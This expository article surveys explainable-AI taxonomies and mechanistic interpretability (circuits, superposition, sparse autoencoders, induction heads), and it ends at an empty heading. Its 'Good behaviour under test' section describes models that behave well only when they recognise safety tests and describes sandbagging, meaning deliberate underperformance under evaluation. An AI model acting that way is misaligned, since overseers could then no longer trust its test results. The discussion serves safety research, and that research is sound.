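# Explainable AI taxonomies of interpretability and the goals of mechanistic reverse engineering

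## Neural networks and two traditions of explaining them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that produces explanations of machine-learning models and their decisions, mostly for people who rely on those decisions or are affected by them. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field in which researchers try to reverse engineer the computation inside a trained neural network into steps a person can understand. Many of them want to do this to catch dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Both fields exist because the people who build neural networks do not know in any detail how the trained networks arrive at their outputs.

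### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the entries on a form. Each layer multiplies its inputs by other numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule (such as turning negative sums into zero) and passes the output to the next layer. A unit that computes one of these sums is called a neuron. The parameters start out random, and a training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets them by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting every parameter in the direction that reduces the errors. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input, change with each input.

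A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as keeping a running total for each token. The total starts as a list of numbers, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result. Attention layers contain several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers are blocks of ordinary neurons that process each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the totals into predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

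A company that owns such a model can print out every parameter and, for any input, every activation. But the printout is billions of unlabeled numbers, and reading them does not tell anyone why the model preferred one word to another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but nobody can say as precisely why a model used a particular word in its summary of a financial document. Amodei borrows Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's description of these systems as grown more than built. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, and the exact structure emerges by itself. Using a machine without understanding it has a precedent. *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people knew steam engines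 worked long before they knew how.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a network on its past loans, and the network turns down an application. The applicant wants to know why, and the law may require the bank to explain. According to Amodei, legal requirements to explain mortgage decisions keep opaque models out of mortgage assessment altogether. A full account of the network's arithmetic would not help the applicant, but a short list of factors might, showing that the refusal depended mostly on existing debts and a missed payment last spring, and hardly at all on the postcode.

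Much of XAI consists of methods for producing lists like that. A saliency map shows how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. In a photograph it highlights pixels, and in the loan file it would highlight entries on the form. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the network, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights then rank the entries. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classes LIME as feature attribution, along with SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs.

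All these methods explain a decision in terms of the input. The applicant learns which entries on the form affected the decision, but not how the network used them to reach it. Two networks could produce the same ranking of entries by different calculations; one might compare debts with income while the other applies a fixed cut-off. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a common reason for studying a network's internals, since many algorithms can solve the same task and success at the task does not reveal which one a network uses. The difference may not matter much to the applicant, but it matters to someone who has to predict what the network will do with an application unlike any it has processed before.

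### Features and circuits

In 2020, saliency methods were the dominant way to interpret image classifiers, but a series of critical papers had made researchers increasingly sceptical of them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, reports that Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods. The term now has several competing definitions, but the early work gives a good idea of what Olah meant.

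Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* to study InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the way a biologist studies tissue under a microscope. They spent thousands of hours examining its individual neurons and connections. Their two basic units were features and circuits. A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle, a floppy ear or a wheel. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but more generally a feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted mixture of neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable task.

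"Feature" means different things in the two fields. In traditional machine learning, it means an attribute of the input data, such as an applicant's income, as in "feature attribution". Even within mechanistic interpretability, Williams and colleagues complain, researchers use the word for both a component in the network and the thing in the world that the component represents.

One of the circuits in *Zoom In* detects cars. A neuron midway through the network has strong connections to window detectors in the upper part of the image patch it covers and to wheel detectors in the lower part. A saliency map of a car photograph might well highlight the wheels, but the weights contain the rule that windows should be above wheels. Such a rule can be tested, and Olah and colleagues insist that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.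 For the curve detectors, they went further and set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm. The handmade version behaved much like the original.

Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the team could find nothing that the three had in common. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to trace, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is really 25 connections mixed together. The car circuit offered a clue to how such neurons arise. In the layer after the car detector, the network had spread its car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

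A popular tool for separating the mixture is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. They hope each feature will stand for one thing, even where the neurons do not. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* because polysemantic neurons are hard to explain concisely. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

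Researchers are again disputing whether large networks are so tangled. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recently argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of the units counted have one main function. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the claim and the reactions to it, accepts the work as solid but objects that the two figures in the advertised jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons are not comparable. It also quotes an observer who noticed that the most enthusiastic reactions came from people outside interpretability research. If Cammarata is right, SAEs solve a smaller problem than their inventors thought, and reading circuits directly from neurons is more realistic.

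### From photographs to text

In 2021 Olah and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned from vision to language. They began with the simplest transformers they could make, with at most two layers, each containing only attention heads. A transformer with no layers can do little more than learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In transformers with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found what they named induction heads.

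An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Given "ABAB", it makes "A" more likely as the next token. The mechanism takes two heads in different layers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how they fit together:

1. The first head copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The second "A" in the string now carries the record "after B".
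2. The second head, working at the final "B", searches the earlier positions for that record and finds the second "A".
3. It copies the "A" it has found into the prediction.

The same steps continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat". They also work on random tokens, so the circuit cannot be a memorised table of common phrases. Because the second head depends on the first head's output, a single-layer model cannot have this circuit.

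Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the tendency of language models to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled an attention head. In-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of in-context learning shifted too. They call the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but acknowledge that it is mainly correlational for large models, where some other change in the same window could be responsible.

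Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure in networks since at least 2016, before mechanistic researchers turned to language models. They had a popular workshop from 2018 and a track at their field's main conference from 2020. They often used probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Circuit analysis was therefore a departure in computer vision but continued existing work in NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the difference between the two groups mostly cultural. Many mechanistic researchers came from outside NLP, often because they worried that language models posed an existential risk, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums. Established NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing methods, and Yonatan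 Belinkov, a founder of the NLP workshop, objected that one paper failed to address about five years of directly relevant work.

Relations have improved, and many NLP researchers now use the word "mechanistic" themselves. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, write that AI safety is the shared goal of both communities. But Saphra and Wiegreffe report only a common curiosity and sense of social responsibility, and they find the worry about catastrophe mostly among the mechanistic researchers.

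### Good behaviour under test

That worry shapes what many mechanistic researchers want from an explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) distinguish the field by its ambition to reverse engineer networks comprehensively and its strong motivation from safety. The broad safety aim is to find, predict or prevent harmful behaviour that tests of a model's outputs may miss.

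A model may behave well in safety tests only because something in the prompts marks them as tests, in which case the good behaviour will stop when the tests do. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to have a harmless version of this flaw. The researchers first trained it on documents stating that it writes Python type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) under evaluation but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means a test. Then they trained it to use type hints in evaluation settings. An examiner who saw only the test results would expect type hints from the deployed model as well. When the researchers added a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the model's activations during evaluation, this suppressed its reaction to being tested and it acted as if deployed.

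The researchers had planted the flaw themselves, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary models have anything similar. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* addresses this question with probes trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. The probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts and correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it. Steering with SAE features provided some evidence that it does, by partially exposing sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test.

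Developers have tried this on commercial models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic identified features that had grown more prominent during the alignment training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and steered against some of them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind lists Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in that model among the cases that influenced his view of how interpretability research should proceed.

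The refused applicant and the safety examiner both want a network explained, and XAI already has distinctions for sorting explanations. They may be post-hoc (extracted after training) or intrinsic (built into the model's own structure), local (about one output) or global (about the model's general patterns), and meant for users or for developers. Writers usually trace these distinctions to a 2016 paper by Zachary Lipton and a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc and specific to the model under study. *What is mechanistic interpretability* raises the question of why a field that is "only" model-specific interpretability needed a new name. But saliency maps, which Olah wanted to get away from, are also post-hoc and usually depend on the particular model's gradients. This leaves open whether the older field's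 distinctions describe mechanistic interpretability, and whether they still do when the purpose is to find out why a model behaves well under test.

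## What Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed

In the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers often preferred linear models to deep neural networks because they considered linear models interpretable. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a table of weights contains everything it has learned. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that papers claiming a model was interpretable rarely defined the word. Lipton argued that unless everyone shared an unwritten definition, the word had no settled meaning and claims about it were "quasi-scientific". The literature suggested that there was no shared definition, since researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons and applied the word to different properties of a model. Lipton concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas.

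### What a test score leaves out

Lipton begins with how researchers normally score models in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. The score depends only on how the model's predictions compare with the right answers on examples held back from training. If people who have seen the score still ask for an interpretation, they must care about something it does not measure. A hiring algorithm, for example, should find productive employees but also be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write ethics as a number to maximise. Lipton's 2018 magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds a simpler example. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a dataset, an image classifier may learn to call every orange thing a basketball, and it will still score well on held-back images from the same dataset.

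Lipton found five things people hope to get from interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Trust is the vaguest. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But a police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately and still not trust it to account for racial bias in its data, or for the effects of the extra policing its forecasts cause. Trust could also mean willingness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model makes mistakes only where people would too, handing over control makes the results no worse.

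Causality is the hope that scientists can use a model's associations to find possible causes to test, such as smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Informativeness is the hope that a model can give a decision-maker more than a prediction. A diagnostic model might show a doctor similar past cases, which can help even if it reveals nothing about the model's inner workings. Under fairness, Lipton discusses courts that use predictions of reoffending, and the right to an explanation in the European Union's then-new rules. Lipton argues that for such explanations to be useful, they must make falsifiable claims, and there must be a way to change the decision if those claims are shown to be false. Little of the published work addressed these requirements.

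Transferability comes closest to the safety use. Lipton takes an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This was correct in the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment most would have given these patients less of it, making the prediction false. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Lipton also considers people who actively work against a model, such as borrowers who improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits without spending more. In all these examples the world changes around the model, and Lipton does not consider a model that itself behaves differently when someone tests it.

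The paper covers only supervised learning, because the claim about linear models came from that field. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and collecting rewards, and which developers now use to train language models. The basic argument probably carries over. Lipton points out that reinforcement learning also needs a well-defined number to maximise, so switching to it would not solve a problem like fairness, where people struggle to define success precisely.

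### Two questions about a model

Lipton divides interpretability methods by the question they answer. Transparency answers "how does the model work?" and may concern the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm. Post-hoc explanations answer "what else can the model tell me?" They include explanations in words, visualisations, saliency maps and other local explanations, and examples that the model treats as similar. People's explanations of their own decisions are also post-hoc, as the brain may use one process to make a decision and another to explain it.

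Lipton calls the division useful but "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques are attempts to find out what a model's parameters signify, which is a question about transparency. The 2018 version keeps the division but omits this caveat.

In Lipton's scheme, an explanation can be post-hoc even if the part of the system that supplies it was trained along with the rest. Lipton does mention, as an advantage, that post-hoc methods can interpret an opaque model after the fact without making it less accurate. But one of the examples is a recommender system by Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec, in which the explanations come from a model of the words in product reviews that was trained together with the recommender.

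Lipton also has no category of intrinsically interpretable models. He denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees (which sort cases through a series of simple questions) are intrinsically interpretable. A person can work through a small one by hand, but with enough inputs, rules or branches, any of them may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Lipton's 2016 paper warns of risks in both post-hoc explanations and the pursuit of transparency, though later writers sometimes cite Lipton as an opponent of post-hoc methods. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), a review, lists Lipton among those who argue that intrinsic interpretations are preferable. Lipton warns that developers may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading explanations, much as admissions officers have credited "leadership" or "originality" for choices that hid racial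 or gender discrimination. Lipton also warns against giving up accuracy for transparency, because a simple model might win doctors' trust but lead to worse care. Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and show that it works. By 2018, Lipton was complaining that researchers had avoided the question of what makes an explanation correct, sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred.

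### The argument from incompleteness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim share Lipton's complaint about vagueness, but they propose to address it through measurement. They write that too much of the field relies on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They call a system interpretable to the extent that someone can explain it, or present it to a person, "in understandable terms". They admit that nobody has a formal definition of explanation, and they hope to develop working definitions through experiments.

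Their case for wanting explanations at all goes roughly like this:

1. People want machine-learning systems to meet criteria beyond accuracy, such as safety and non-discrimination.
2. Often nobody can state these criteria completely. Engineers may be unable to list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory.
3. Developers cannot directly optimise a system for a criterion that they cannot fully state, and they cannot fully measure whether the system meets it.
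4. If the system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound by the criteria they care about.
5. Explanations are therefore useful where the formal statement of the problem is incomplete.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and take that into account. When a problem is incomplete, something is missing from the calculation itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept that many systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem and tested the solutions thoroughly enough. Their examples include aircraft collision avoidance and postal code sorting.

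Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five kinds of incompleteness: safety, scientific understanding, ethics, mismatched objectives, and trade-offs between competing goals. On safety, they argue that nobody can fully test a complex system because nobody can list all the situations in which it might fail. Testers may be unable to run every possible input or flag every undesirable output. Among the safety work they cite is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, and four colleagues. Their paper, a founding work of XAI, therefore took its safety motive partly from people who later led mechanistic interpretability.

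Mismatched objectives arise when a system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without considering how likely patients are to follow the treatment. It would score very well on cholesterol control, so someone would have to look at how it chooses treatments to notice the omission.

The fourth step is the weak point, because checking an explanation only helps if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computes. Lipton's admissions officers gave reasons that anyone could understand, and checking them would have exposed nothing. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition requires understandable terms but does not mention faithfulness, although their argument depends on it. Some of their proposed experiments would partly address this omission, since participants have to predict the model's output from the explanation.

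Showing that a model is safe has also become harder since 2017. Doshi-Velez and Kim worried that there are too many situations to test, a problem that more testing can reduce. But if a model behaves well because it recognises tests, more tests of the same kind will produce more good results without providing more evidence that it is safe. This strengthens the argument for examining the model's internals and makes the faithfulness of explanations even more important.

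### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a taxonomy of ways to evaluate explanations. People may try out an explanation on a real task or a simplified one, or researchers may use a formal measure without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested collecting data before classifying the explanations themselves.

The data would form a matrix with a row for every real-world task and a column for every method. Each cell would record how well the method worked on the task. One cell might contain the results of using a decision tree of depth less than four to help doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. An algorithm would then search the matrix for a few hidden factors that account for the results. One technique they suggest is matrix factorisation. In its basic form, it gives each task *i* a short list of numbers *u* and each method *j* a list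 *v* of the same length, and adjusts them until the performance *M* in each cell is close to the sum of their products:

*M*(*i*, *j*) ≈ *u*(*i*, 1) × *v*(*j*, 1) + *u*(*i*, 2) × *v*(*j*, 2) + … + *u*(*i*, *k*) × *v*(*j*, *k*)

Here *k* is the number of hidden factors. If a task and a method both score high on a factor, that factor raises the method's predicted performance on the task. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict which films a viewer will like from other viewers' ratings, and the matrix could likewise suggest methods for a new task. But the factors are unlabeled columns of numbers, so researchers would have to guess why certain tasks or methods score alike on a factor, and then check the guess.

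Filling the matrix would take a lot of work, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared collections of problems that need human input, such as loan cases in which a system has to help a lawyer decide whether there was discrimination, ideally with domain experts available to judge the results. In the meantime, they offered some guesses about the factors, which researchers could test more easily on simulated tasks. The distinction between local and global explanation is among these guesses, under a heading that begins with "Hypothesis".

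Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that the kind of explanation a task needs depends on four factors. The first is whether the task needs global interpretability, which means knowing what patterns are present in general, or local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for a specific decision. Someone studying how galaxies form needs global interpretability, while a rejected loan applicant needs local interpretability. The second is which part of the problem is incomplete, and how badly. People may ask about a self-driving car out of general curiosity, to check that it drives safely in cities, or to find the exact sensor readings that would make it leave the road by ten centimetres. The third is time, since a decision at a patient's bedside cannot wait hours for someone to study an explanation. The fourth is the user's expertise. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention doctors, hospital ethicists, safety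 engineers and machine-learning researchers, and expect them to want different things.

Doshi-Velez and Kim have a separate list of guesses about methods, such as what units an explanation consists of, how many it has and how it combines them. Neither list includes the division between post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability. They wanted some evaluations to be done without regard to whether the explanation is the model itself or something extracted from it afterwards.

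Doshi-Velez and Kim expected to refine their list as evidence came in, but they gave researchers a reason to start using its terms before there was any. In their conclusion, they urge researchers to adopt a common vocabulary and to state whether their work concerns the global or the local scale.

### How the guesses became axes

The change happened within about a year. Guidotti and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list global and local interpretability, time limitation and the nature of user expertise as "dimensions" of a model's interpretability. Much of the wording is close to that of Doshi-Velez and Kim, down to the compliance and safety engineers in the list of users. But the list is no longer presented as a hypothesis, and it omits the factor about incompleteness, which connected it to the reason for wanting explanations. "Global" now describes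 a model whose whole logic a person can follow, rather than a task that calls for general patterns. The survey itself shows that the evidence was thin. Most of the works it covers indicate only implicitly whether they are global or local, few consider the user's expertise, and none reports a real experiment on how long an explanation takes to understand.

*Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020) attributes three dimensions to Guidotti and colleagues: level, time and user expertise. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites both papers for the meaning of "local" and calls the distinction important. The problem that the matrix was meant to solve remained. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) found a "stark disconnect" between the narrow technical objectives that researchers optimised and the broad, vague uses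 they claimed for their methods.

Lipton's division also changed, and two papers from 2018 use almost the same terms for incompatible versions of it. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* separates intrinsic from post-hoc interpretability by when a model becomes interpretable, then applies global and local as a second distinction, so an explanation can be both post-hoc and global. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* puts global interpretability under Lipton's transparency and local interpretability under post-hoc, which leaves no obvious place for post-hoc global explanations.

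Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sorted about 400 publications into transparent models and post-hoc techniques. They defined explainable AI relative to an audience, as AI that produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand to that audience. They list nine goals, including all five of Lipton's desiderata, and name the main audiences for each. Fairness, for example, is matched to regulators and the people whom decisions affect, and transferability to domain experts and data scientists. They largely treat expertise as a matter of job title, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it as how experienced someone is in a task. Their goals also leave out safety, which Doshi-Velez and Kim had listed as a separate reason for interpretability in 2017. They write that linear and logistic regression clearly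 meet all three of Lipton's kinds of transparency, though they accept that non-experts may need post-hoc techniques to understand these models.

Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* turned these distinctions into questions that students can ask about any method. In an older edition, the chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* classifies methods as intrinsic or post-hoc, model-specific or model-agnostic, and local or global. Model-agnostic methods work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs, while model-specific methods depend on the internals of a particular kind of model. Neither Lipton nor Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed the distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods. Another chapter, *Scope of Interpretability*, cites Lipton for the idea of comprehending a whole model at once and places it at the "global, holistic"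 end of a scale, with single predictions at the other end. Lipton had used the idea to define the strictest form of transparency, and Molnar moved it to the local-global axis.

Molnar limits the intrinsic examples to *short* decision trees and *sparse* linear models (those with few weights), and doubts that anyone can really picture even a linear model with five inputs. In the current edition, *Methods Overview* arranges the axes as a tree. Post-hoc methods divide into model-agnostic and model-specific, and only the model-agnostic ones divide further into local and global. The study of features inside a neural network falls on the model-specific branch, where the tree does not separate local from global explanations. Molnar warns that the lines between categories are blurry. For example, multiplying each input of a linear model by its weight and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley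 values, which people usually regard as a model-agnostic, post-hoc explanation.

### Eleven taxonomies compared

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven taxonomy papers from 2019 to 2021, chosen as representative rather than by a systematic search. The only distinctions common to all eleven were stage (before or after training), applicability (model-specific or model-agnostic) and scope (local or global), so audience was not among them. The papers otherwise differed on which categories matter, and one proposed more than thirty dimensions.

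The taxonomies also put some methods in different categories. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, appeared as a surrogate model in one taxonomy, as explanation by simplification in a second and as feature importance in a third. The first two are names for the same category, but feature importance is a different kind of category, which LIME also fits. Of two gradient-related methods, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, one taxonomy listed only the first as working by perturbing the input, and another listed only the second. Speith argues that many of the categories overlap even though the diagrams present them as exclusive. For instance, a very large decision tree may be incomprehensible as a whole while each of its decisions is easy to trace.

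Speith suggests keeping the three core axes and adding others for how a method works and what it produces. Speith also raises faithfulness, under the name "fidelity", as a possible further dimension. It comes surprisingly late, and only as an optional extra, given that Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument fails without it. Søgaard, by contrast, compared ten taxonomies and argues for fewer dimensions. Most of the taxonomies distinguish local from global and intrinsic from post-hoc, and Søgaard argues that all the additional dimensions bring inconsistency or redundancy.

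### The axes in 2026

The standard scheme is still in use. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, cover more than 100 studies of AI for reading tissue samples and classify the methods along three "orthogonal" axes: stage, type and scope. They add that most methods in their field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) gives the same three distinctions as its examples. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) calls the timing of an explanation the most fundamental distinction. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes its own framework, describes the three as the usual way to organise explanation methods. It finds them useful for comparing techniques but notes that richer schemes also record stakeholders and mechanisms.

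Misattributions also persist. Innani and colleagues credit Lipton with a distinction between interpretability, which comes from a model's own structure or outputs, and explainability, which someone adds. But Lipton treats both transparency and post-hoc explanation as forms of interpretability. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026), a small comparison of three methods, gives linear models and decision trees as the standard examples of intrinsic interpretability. It omits Molnar's qualifiers "short" and "sparse" and so repeats the claim that Lipton set out to refute.

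*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the scheme to mechanistic interpretability. It classifies SAEs as post-hoc analysis, together with the early feature-attribution methods, partly because an SAE only approximates the activations it reconstructs. This classification fits the timing of the work, since researchers apply an SAE to an already trained network, but it fits Lipton's two questions less clearly, because they use the SAE to find out how the network works.

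## What reverse engineering a network aims to deliver

A programmer usually writes source code, which has readable names such as "balance" and "interest_rate". A compiler translates it into a binary, a long series of elementary machine instructions, and normally discards the names. Someone who has only the binary, perhaps because it is a virus, can reverse engineer it by working back from the instructions to something like the original source code. Elhage and colleagues, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe credit with the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, had this process in mind when they described their work on transformers in 2021. They wanted to turn a transformer's detailed computations into something as readable as source code. They hoped this would help researchers explain known safety problems, discover new ones and perhaps even anticipate those of models not yet built.

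### Source code that nobody wrote

The comparison works well up to a point. Nelson Elhage, a software engineer by background and lead author of the 2021 paper, notes on a personal blog that one can follow a model's "execution" step by step, as one can with a binary. In both cases, people lack the higher-level algorithms and names that would help them predict what the system will do. A network is in some ways convenient to study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can measure every activation exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly and change any number at any moment. A physicist would need to see and move individual atoms at will to have the same access.

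But a network develops through training, so there is no original source code to recover, and a readable version may never have existed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network uses to generalise beyond its training data, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. They also accept that a network may have memorised some of its answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and an accurate account of such a network might be almost as long as its list of parameters.

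Without an original, it is also less obvious what a correct answer would be. For example, one person might multiply 12 by 15 by adding 12 × 10 and 12 × 5, while another adds 15 × 10 and 15 × 2, and both get 180. If a machine uses the second method, an explanation based on the first would predict its outputs perfectly but be wrong about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement in the steps explanatory faithfulness. By their definition, an explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer, *s*(*i*), are close to the model's real activations, *x*(*i*), at every layer *i*, for inputs drawn from some chosen range.

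The range of inputs on which researchers check an explanation matters for safety. If they check it only on ordinary text, an explanation can match the model's steps there, and so be faithful over that range, but still fail on the rare inputs that a safety examiner worries about.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. Two are about methods and two are about people.

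The narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic" comes from causal mechanisms. Research qualifies if it identifies what inside the network causes some or all of the change from input to output. The account of induction heads meets this definition. Tests that compare only inputs with outputs don't, because they don't examine the network's internals. Studies that only correlate activations with certain inputs don't either, because they don't show that the activations cause anything. The broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals, including such correlations. A probe that detects evaluation awareness meets the broad definition, but the work would need an intervention, such as steering, to meet the narrow one.

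In the narrow cultural sense, mechanistic interpretability is whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers this way by whether the lead authors entered the field through that community or the AI alignment researchers around it. In the broad cultural sense, the term covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models. Even a LIME explanation of a language model would then be mechanistic, and the term would no longer distinguish this work from saliency maps, as Olah intended when he coined it.

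Saphra and Wiegreffe think some of this drift was inevitable, because reverse engineering a network requires first inspecting its parts, and researchers then came to treat inspection as the whole job. Others ask for a complete causal path from input to output. Most of the early work fails this standard, including the work on induction heads, which doesn't explain how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating pattern or how it gets from the attended tokens to its final prediction.

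The word "mechanistic" is ambiguous, so a company that reports mechanistic evidence about a model's safety could mean either a tested causal account of a behaviour or a correlation observed in the activations.

### Four conditions for an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter definition, in which mechanistic interpretability produces explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. "Ontic", a term from the philosophy of science, means that an explanation refers to things that really exist in the system, rather than being merely useful for understanding it.

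| Condition | Requirement | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network, not the larger system around it | An induction head copies a token that followed the same word earlier | A chatbot gave two different answers because its software picks tokens partly at random |
| Ontic | It refers to things actually present in the network | A neuron detects cars using its connections to window and wheel detectors | A LIME ranking, whose weights belong to a second model fitted to the network's outputs |
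| Causal-mechanistic | It traces the steps by which causes produce the effect | One attention head records the previous token and a later head searches for that record | A probe can tell test prompts from real ones, so the model must behave well because it recognises tests |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong | If these weights really detect curves, handmade weights following the same rule will detect them too | A neuron responds to cats and cars because it represents "something important in the picture" |

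An explanation can meet some of the four conditions and miss others. For example, LIME's ranking makes predictions that an experiment could refute, but it does not refer to anything inside the network. It may still be just what the refused loan applicant needs. An explanation can also meet all four conditions and be false, because the conditions specify only what kind of claim a researcher is making.

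The model-level condition is the most problematic one for safety uses. Commercial AI agents run for hours, call other programs, read web pages and choose tokens partly at random. If an agent does something harmful, part of the reason may be in a web page it read at the start, which an account of the network alone will not include.

### Taking a network apart

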